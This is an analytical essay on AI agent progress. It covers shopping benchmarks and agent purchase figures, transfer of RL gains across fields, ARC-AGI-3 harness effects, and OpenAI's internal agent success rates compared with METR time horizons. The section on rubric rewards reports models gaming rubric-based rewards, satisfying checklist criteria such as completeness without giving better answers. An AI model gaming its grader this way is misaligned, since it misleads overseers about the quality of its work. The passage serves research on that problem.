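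Shopping is part of a broader skill, operating websites and software, and the older benchmarks for that skill show rapid progress. WebArena, from 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The best agent at launch, based on GPT-4, completed 14% of them, and people completed 78%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58% for its own model behind Operator, its first web agent. OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks on a desktop computer. The best model at launch completed 12% of them, and people completed 72%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7% for its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a corrected version of the test.

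In tau-bench, also from 2024, the agent works for a shop or airline and handles returns, exchanges and bookings for a simulated customer. The grader compares the company's final database with the correct result. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% on all eight tries. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight tries, so it was reliable on some tasks and poor on others. In February 2025, Anthropic reported 81% on single tries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

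OSWorld 2.0 replaced the short tasks with much longer ones in 2026, and the best agent at launch fully completed 20.6% of them. Because the new tasks are harder, a chart that joined the two versions would show a drop from 73% to 21% within months, even though agents had not become less capable.

The score also counts only "fully completed" tasks, so a fairly capable agent can score low because errors accumulate in the way LeCun described. By his formula, an agent that gets each of ten parts right 85% of the time completes 85% of the parts on average but the whole task only 20% of the time. At 95% per part, it completes the whole task 60% of the time.

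AI models have clearly improved at computer use, which fits METR's comparison of fields. But these benchmarks consist of copied sites and software with automatic graders, the kind of practice material that laboratories can buy. They are good evidence that ability rises where such material exists, but weaker evidence of how models perform in live shops with real customers.

### Referrals and purchases

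Companies released shopping features before agents were reliable on these tests. By the 2025 holiday season, OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy from Etsy and some Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT, according to Observer's *How A.I. Is Changing Black Friday Shopping Forever* (2025). Amazon's assistant could buy a product automatically once its price fell within a set budget.

Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, can search for a product, fill in the forms and pay with a single-use card from Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. OpenAI followed on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents pay. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that the wallet was at first available only to a limited group of American subscribers, who had to approve every purchase.

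The most impressive statistics about AI shopping measure referrals, where a person clicks a chatbot's link and then does the buying. On Black Friday 2026, visitors who arrived this way brought American retailers 126% more revenue per visit than other visitors, according to Adobe data in PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). This may be partly because people who have already researched a product in a chat are closer to buying it.

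Broader categories give even larger numbers. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, said AI and agents influenced $67 billion of sales in the week of Black Friday 2025, about a fifth of orders. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* found little outside data to support this. A recommendation on a shop's own website could count as influence even if the customer did the rest of the shopping themselves.

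Completed purchases by agents are far rarer. Agents spent about $20 million through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier, a figure Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) gives for comparison. Link handles only some agent purchases, but wider estimates are also low. The consulting firm Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, or 0.2% by value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

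Agents' purchases go beyond ordinary shopping. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that travel made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in one week of November, and goods about a third. It also reports that agents accounted for only about 500 of the 320 million rides and orders on Uber in the last week of October.

Daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold from this tiny base between early September and mid-November. CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that agents spent 95% more through Link on Black Friday than a week earlier, while Adobe's figure for all American online retail rose 245%, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. The comparison is rough because agents also buy travel, but it suggests that people did most of their extra holiday shopping themselves.

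### Why so few people let agents buy

Agents' weak ability can by itself explain some of the caution. In a Visa test described by iProUP, 22 agents made 15 purchases each of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. Under the earlier illustrative figures, where a good purchase saves $10 and a bad one costs $40, an agent with that record would lose its user an average of $11.50 per purchase. If the user spent $2 worth of time reviewing each order and caught every mistake, the agent would instead save an average of $3.70. It therefore makes sense for a company to require approval and for shoppers to use AI mainly for research.

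Websites can also refuse to let agents in, which is a separate obstacle. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. A judge barred the agent from the site in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law against computer hacking, because it was the customers who accessed the site. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling covers only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit can continue, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

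The decision did not force Amazon to admit agents, and later in September the company blocked Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. According to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Walmart plans to admit Muse under its own rules, and Amazon is reportedly reconsidering its block.

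Blocked access cannot be the main obstacle everywhere. CoinTurk reports that the fraud-prevention company Accertify found orders by agents at 55% of the retailers it studied, but that agents still made well under 1% of all purchases. If blocked sites were the whole problem, agents should have a much larger share of purchases at the shops that allow them.

Liability rules make it riskier for customers to let an agent shop for them. Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys as authorised by the shopper, so the shopper pays for its mistakes. Wells Fargo introduced similar terms for its customers in November, and JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging in with customers' passwords. Better training data would make errors less frequent but would not determine who pays for the rest.

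Demand is the hardest obstacle to isolate, because people may avoid agents for any of these reasons. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* cites a Salesforce figure that about 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy something. In Visa's survey, only 23% of American adults trusted generative AI to make payments for them. Some of this reluctance would probably fade if agents became reliable. According to Inc. Russia, more than half of the people who had bought something through Link's agent wallet did so again. But in a survey cited by iProUP, only 9% would let AI buy gifts without checking them. A better agent may not change that, since choosing a present is often part of giving it.

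Missing data is therefore a good explanation for part of the gap in ability, but not for the gap in use. ShopSimulator shows that targeted practice can raise a weak model's average success rate from about 13% to 42%. The Shopee results show that general-purpose models are improving too, even on preferences the customer never states in the request. Neither test follows a purchase until a real customer decides whether to keep it. An agent trained on records of such decisions would still need shops to allow it and customers willing to pay for its mistakes.

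## Whether skills learned in coding and mathematics carry over

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another. If practice at coding also made models better at shopping, for example, a laboratory would need little shopping data. Strong transfer would improve models even in fields where data is scarce, but if transfer is weak, laboratories have to fund progress in each field separately.

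A ratio makes the disagreement more precise:

τ = (gain in field B from training on field A) / (gain in field B from as much training on field B)

If coding practice raises success at shopping by 6 percentage points, and the same amount of shopping practice raises it by 20, τ is 6/20, or 0.3. People who expect strong transfer predict a high τ and shopping gains that continue as the laboratory adds more coding, while people who expect weak transfer predict a low τ, or gains that stop early, after which only shopping data helps. Whether the gains continue may matter more than the ratio, because coding tasks are so plentiful that a laboratory could accept a low τ if more coding kept improving shopping.

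To measure whether these skills carry over, a laboratory could train one copy of a base model on coding and mathematics and another on shopping, then test both in shops that neither had seen. It could then repeat the coding and mathematics training with ten times as many tasks. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models, because the companies don't release their base models or list their RL environments. When a new model shops better than the last, they can't tell whether coding practice helped or the company bought more copied shops for training. Researchers have therefore run the experiment on small open models, mostly with short written questions instead of long tasks for agents.

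### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, using only mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model. Another practised with GRPO, with a correct final answer as the reward. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind, in per cent:

| Tests | Before | After imitation | After RL |
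|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

RL on mathematics helped everywhere, while imitation seriously hurt performance on the simpler tasks. But much of the transfer came from a few large gains. On the planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with RL and to 68.6 with imitation. Because such different methods produced similar gains, the base model's low score was probably due in part to how it presented its answers. Without that test, RL's gain on other reasoning tasks is about 10 points. Among the simpler tasks, RL raised the score on a test of questions about a conversation from 10.0 to 28.2, but raised scores on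 the other three by only 4 points on average.

Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. For RL on the simpler tasks, it is 29%. Leaving out the conversation test reduces it to about 5%, so the index is an unreliable basis for claims about general ability.

They think imitation does the damage because it pulls the model towards another model's way of writing, while RL reinforces the model's own attempts. In their measurements, RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did. Their measure of how far the model's internal states moved fits this explanation less well. On the simpler tasks, the shift was almost the same for RL (36.9) and for the imitation model in the table (38.2), although the RL model scored 53 and the imitation model 21.

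Answer formats also make transfer harder to measure in later studies. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a model to find counterexamples raised its score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, from 13% to 65%. The base model had scored so low largely because it didn't follow the required answer format. Imitation training fixed this and brought the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning added the last 10 points, which are better evidence of transfer.

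In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring τ. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers. They trained another on open-ended chat requests, with scores from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to rate whole answers.

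| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, a harder competition | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval, short coding tasks | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended chat | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended chat | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

τ is 0.45 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.71 on Arena-Hard for transfer from mathematics to chat. For transfer from chat to mathematics, it is 0.93 on MATH-500 and 0.61 on the harder AIME problems. Transfer was substantial in both directions, but training in the field itself still worked better, especially for hard problems and open-ended requests.

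More checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, which was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests, about the same as the copy trained on only 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing only the grader also made little difference, as the AlpacaEval score rose only to 34.3 when the reward model graded the mathematics prompts. These results fit the prediction that gains from a distant field stop early.

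Another language model judged the chat tests, which is a weakness because a copy trained to score well with one model may also score well with a similar one. The copy trained on chat wrote longer answers, for instance, but it still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting, so style explains only part of its lead.

How well skills carry over also depends on the field used for training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. It reports guaranteed minimum levels of accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on SQL lowered it by 4 points in mathematics. A program can check SQL as easily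 as mathematics, so training in a field where answers can be checked does not necessarily improve skills in other fields.

### Whether RL adds anything new

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, coding scores rose by about 24 points whether the model practised on mathematics or chat. It seems unlikely that both kinds of practice taught it to program. A simpler explanation is that the model had already gained the ability in pretraining, and almost any sensible RL made it easier to use. Most of the gain in mathematics and coding came with the first 1,000 prompts, and such quick improvement fits this explanation.

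Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt to 60%, users will notice a large improvement, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

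Yue and colleagues compared several base models with versions that other researchers had trained with RL on mathematics, code or visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. RL had made the model more reliable on most problems, but it almost never solved some that the base model had solved occasionally.

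Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The base model solved 25 of the hardest questions in one set, and researchers who checked its answers by hand found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve. Together with the results of Huan and colleagues, this suggests that the method that is better at adding new abilities is also more likely to damage old ones.

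If Yue and colleagues are right, coding practice can make a model better at shopping only to the extent that pretraining already covered what a shopper needs to know. Pretraining data includes plenty about shoes, so better habits of comparing and checking should help a model choose a pair. But coding will not supply the missing records of buyers' preferences.

The finding's practical importance is easy to exaggerate. A shopping agent can't buy 128 pairs of shoes and keep the best one, so a higher success rate on the first attempt is what a shopper needs. The experiments also used small models and far less RL than the leading laboratories use. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale RL, and practice on tasks that take many steps and involve tools, might produce new abilities.

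The later evidence is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the base model on a set of 90 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. That may be too few to show the reversal, which sometimes appeared only after hundreds of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base if the training tasks follow a suitable curriculum. Whether RL can add abilities in principle is therefore less settled than what it did in the 2025 experiments.

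### Why scores rise together

Results from the leading models could be evidence of strong transfer, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. A single component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

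These correlations could arise without any transfer. Among children aged 4 to 14, the taller ones know more words, but only because they tend to be older. Newer models likewise have more training compute, better methods and more data of every kind. A laboratory that bought coding environments, mathematics problems and replica shops every year would produce models that improved at all three, even if practice in one field did not help with the others. Epoch AI gives release dates as one reason for the high correlations. For its component analysis, it also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the results look more uniform than they are.

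The Epoch AI post calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines performance at unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance at all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work because customers want all of the abilities.

A smaller second component gives a little support to the contingent view. It separates models that are unusually good at operating computers, relative to their overall level, from those that are unusually good at vision and the hardest mathematics. Several Claude models were at the computer-use end and GPT-5 was at the other, which matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents at the time. However, the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and one company's priorities are weak evidence of how much transfer a better training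 method could achieve.

The post suggests finding an unusual test that no model has trained for and checking whether scores on it still rise with general capability. Secret training data is again the obstacle, because outsiders don't know which tests are unusual for a given model.

METR's comparison of fields has this problem too. METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores and human completion times. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in its own software tests. METR found that computer use was far behind software and reasoning but was improving at a similar rate.

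Strong transfer would produce a common growth rate, but so would equal investment. The gap may also have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, since better reasoning doesn't help much when an agent misses the button. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, reports that such clicks were involved in 75% of the failures examined.

Self-driving is an exception. The distance that Tesla's driving software covers between failures doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for horizons on competition mathematics. This software is separate from the language models, so coding practice could not have helped it. Its slower progress is consistent with skills transferring among the language models' fields, but it could also be because driving data is slow to collect and mistakes are dangerous. METR cautions that almost everything else in the comparison is a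 benchmark, and that benchmarks are easy to improve on with RL because they are cheap to run and score.

People who used the first reasoning models saw less transfer than the benchmarks might suggest. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that many in the industry hoped RL on mathematics and coding would carry over to messier work, since training models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well across all kinds of requests. But during 2025 the reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code without learning to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had made him expect human-level AI later than before.

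Agents did improve around the start of 2026, but Wiblin credits Anthropic's training on such tasks rather than transfer from reasoning. His account is useful evidence of what people in the industry saw, but it is not a controlled test. A model can fail to book a flight because it reasons badly, clicks in the wrong place or can't access the airline's site, and only the first is directly about transfer from mathematics. The contrast he draws fits the later experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which training on varied chat requests improved mathematics and coding almost as much as direct practice did.

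### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the unusual test that Epoch AI wanted. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then apply both lessons in later levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a small studio designed the games to be unlike existing video games and unlike each other, and to contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the studio kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

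The score measures how quickly an agent learns, in actions rather than minutes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents one very short solution from dominating the result.

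When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses differ in what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

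OpenAI showed the importance of memory in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company benefits from a setup that raises its scores, but its complaint about the original setup was reasonable because its products retain reasoning in the same way.

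Some of the models' early failure therefore happened because the test made them forget, not because they couldn't learn. But a change of harness can't explain the whole rise, because on the private games with the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

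The Provider Adapter also differs from software written for particular games. In one early experiment, such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's memory settings contain no advice about any game, and Astra did well across the whole private set with them.

According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By this measure it needed less experience than a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage. Astra's learning still cost far more, at about $340 to $475 per game depending on the harness, compared with about $13 per game for human testers plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed.

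The results are strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but weaker evidence that this ability came from coding and mathematics. A laboratory could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told about it. The private games in the new version differ more from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. OpenAI has not published a list of the games in Astra's training.

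Even if Astra had never seen a similar game, the test leaves out much of what makes shopping hard. Its games have fixed rules and a definite win, and the next level begins when the player succeeds. An agent can discover a game's hidden rules by pressing keys, but it can't discover a shopper's taste that way, and the shopper may not know it either. The paper argued in spring that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback. Astra's success counts against the need for much background knowledge, but it hardly tests the need for exact feedback, because the games provide it.

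### Rewards without an answer key

Laboratories don't have to wait for transfer if they can produce usable scores for work that a program cannot check. One method is the reward model that Yin and colleagues used for chat. Another is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request, which a language model then applies to each answer. For a request to plan a birthday dinner, the criteria might be that the plan stays within the budget, accounts for a guest's allergy and gives a reason for the choice of restaurant. A simple rubric reward is

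R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where sᵢ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The training program can use R just as it uses the result of a software test.

Writing good rubrics by hand is slow, so researchers train models to do it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric and another uses it to choose between two answers. Training rewards choices that match recorded human preferences. This reduces the work of writing rubrics, but people still have to supply the preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes adapting the criteria to each pair of answers under a fixed set of general principles, rather than scoring each answer separately.

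Some results from mixed training are encouraging. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining checkable problems with open-ended questions graded by rubrics gave better results than either type of reward alone. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat requests and let the reward model grade both. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3 to 54.0 while its MATH-500 score hardly changed, so training for open-ended work does not have to come at the expense of mathematics.

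But a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving a better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't have it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria for whether something is present, such as completeness. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, eight for mentioning particular things and two for accuracy. An inaccurate answer that mentions all eight things scores 80%, while an accurate one that mentions five scores 70%, so training would favour the worse answer.

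A better judge didn't solve the problem, because it applied the same incomplete list of criteria more faithfully. Developers can add the missing criteria only after someone notices a failure. The designers of copied shops face the same difficulty.

Model-graded rewards also require a model that can recognise good work. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November 2026 update. If a laboratory used such scores as rewards, it would train models to produce arguments that the grader overrates. Laboratories can at least identify the fields where this is likely to happen by comparing a model's grades with experts' grades before training. A few hundred expert grades cost much less than expert demonstrations of every task.

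## Whether gains on tests appear in real work

A model can improve on many benchmarks and still disappoint its users. Preparing a task for a benchmark usually removes some of its difficulty. Until 2026, outsiders had few ways to tell how much difference this made. Then OpenAI began to publish estimates of how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them.

### How a test differs from a job

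Suppose an online shop's customers keep abandoning their orders at checkout, and a manager asks a programmer to fix it. The programmer has to find out why customers leave, ask colleagues which parts of the page can change, and decide when the result is good enough. A designer turning this job into a benchmark task would need something like "make the address form accept foreign postcodes, so that these twelve tests pass". This task still requires real programming, but the designer has already diagnosed the problem.

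In a passage Witkin quotes from its original paper on time horizons, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. Lee adds that workplace goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

Benchmark tasks also need little background knowledge. An employee knows which parts of the code break easily and what the company tried last year, but test designers have to supply such information or write tasks that don't require it. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so a model with a two-hour horizon may replace much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

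Benchmarks also grade models in ways similar to how they were graded during reinforcement learning. Learning to keep editing until the tests pass helps a model on benchmarks, but it is less useful in a job without tests. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies had focused their efforts and answers are easy to verify, and may not extend to other work.

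### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI published these estimates in November 2026 for research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, this method would give a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI revised the method for its November report, so the two reports are not directly comparable.

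The September report also counted successes in which a researcher had stepped in to help. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed such help at least once. The November figures are therefore a stricter measure, and they understate how often the agents were useful.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. So even at OpenAI, agents were not yet good at building the training environments that are lacking in fields where AI is weaker.

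OpenAI warned that part of the overall rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, and the rest are inference code, with a rate of 25%, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three-fifths of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 57% even if the agents haven't improved.

A shift towards easier work may explain part of the rise in the agents' success rate. According to the September report, technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew most between January and August, and agents do well at both. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate. Only a very large shift towards easy work could explain the whole rise, so the agents probably did improve. Testing the March models on October's tasks would show the size of the improvement.

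### Tests of judgment

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that a program cannot grade to METR's November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

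The two findings are compatible if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. Together they suggest that models are improving at this task from a low level. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Each measurement takes experts' time, and their standards may change as they see better designs.

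In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*). If such a test treats human raters' scores as correct, a model loses marks for disagreeing with the raters even when it has noticed a flaw they missed, and people with an education similar to the raters' have an advantage.

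In a political science test, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' research proposals with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the shortage of data on research taste, since published papers seldom record the questions a researcher considered and dropped.

Models can also struggle with research whose result is easy to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. When METR tested six models on it, the volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 worth of human work, so $10,000 would yield about 4%. With up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8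 about 1.5%. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

The volunteers had already found the easier improvements, as researchers in an established field usually have. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were unoriginal. Even with an automatic grader to help identify good ideas, a model still has to generate them.

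Newer models may do better on the speedrun. But Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from another test, InnovationEval. Agents can speed up researchers without replacing them, so this conclusion is consistent with METR's estimate, which thezvi discusses, that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

### Naam's 16 minutes

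The best-known comparison of benchmarks with real work, *The Real World vs the Graphs* by the writer Ramez Naam, uses the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google.

Naam compares these figures with a projection based on the models METR had tested, among which the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending this pattern to newer models gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, is more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June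 to October than these forecasts implied.

Other evidence points to a gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. It is harder to say how large the gap is or what it means.

Part of the 33-fold gap may come from measuring human time in different ways. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, the gap could shrink to about 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or roughly seven to twelve months of progress if horizons double every four to seven months. But ten is the upper end of the range, and with a factor of three, an elevenfold gap would remain. An AI classifier's guess about "a human" also may not refer to an expert.

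Part of the 33-fold gap also comes from the projection, which depends on a rule that may not hold for newer models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Ambiguous or impossible requests make an 80% success rate especially hard to reach. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Mistakes by the classifier have a similar effect. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but an 80% horizon still depends far more on getting this correction right than a 50% horizon does.

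People also write requests differently when they can correct the agent later. A researcher may type one vague sentence, look at the result and add a second, because this is quicker than writing full instructions. The researcher gets what they wanted with little effort, even though the agent didn't finish the task alone. METR has to give complete instructions because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions.

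Agents given very clear instructions sometimes do better than expected from their measured horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Agents can apparently complete some tasks that would take a person several weeks while failing at some that would take half an hour, so a single horizon for "real work" is as misleading as a single horizon for benchmarks.

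Naam's claim of slow improvement seems to conflict with OpenAI's rising success rates, but both may be right. METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the horizons behind those rates if 2.8 hours stands for the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer one:

| Estimated horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

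By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The two diverged because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

These figures are estimates from lines that each rest on two points, and the 80% figures extend those lines far below two hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes corrections and this one doesn't. But the calculation shows how an agent could become much more useful for long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what researchers can delegate without checking. His claim that improvement is much slower than forecast is weaker, because it depends on choosing 80% success rather than 50%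 as the threshold.

### What unreliable success is worth

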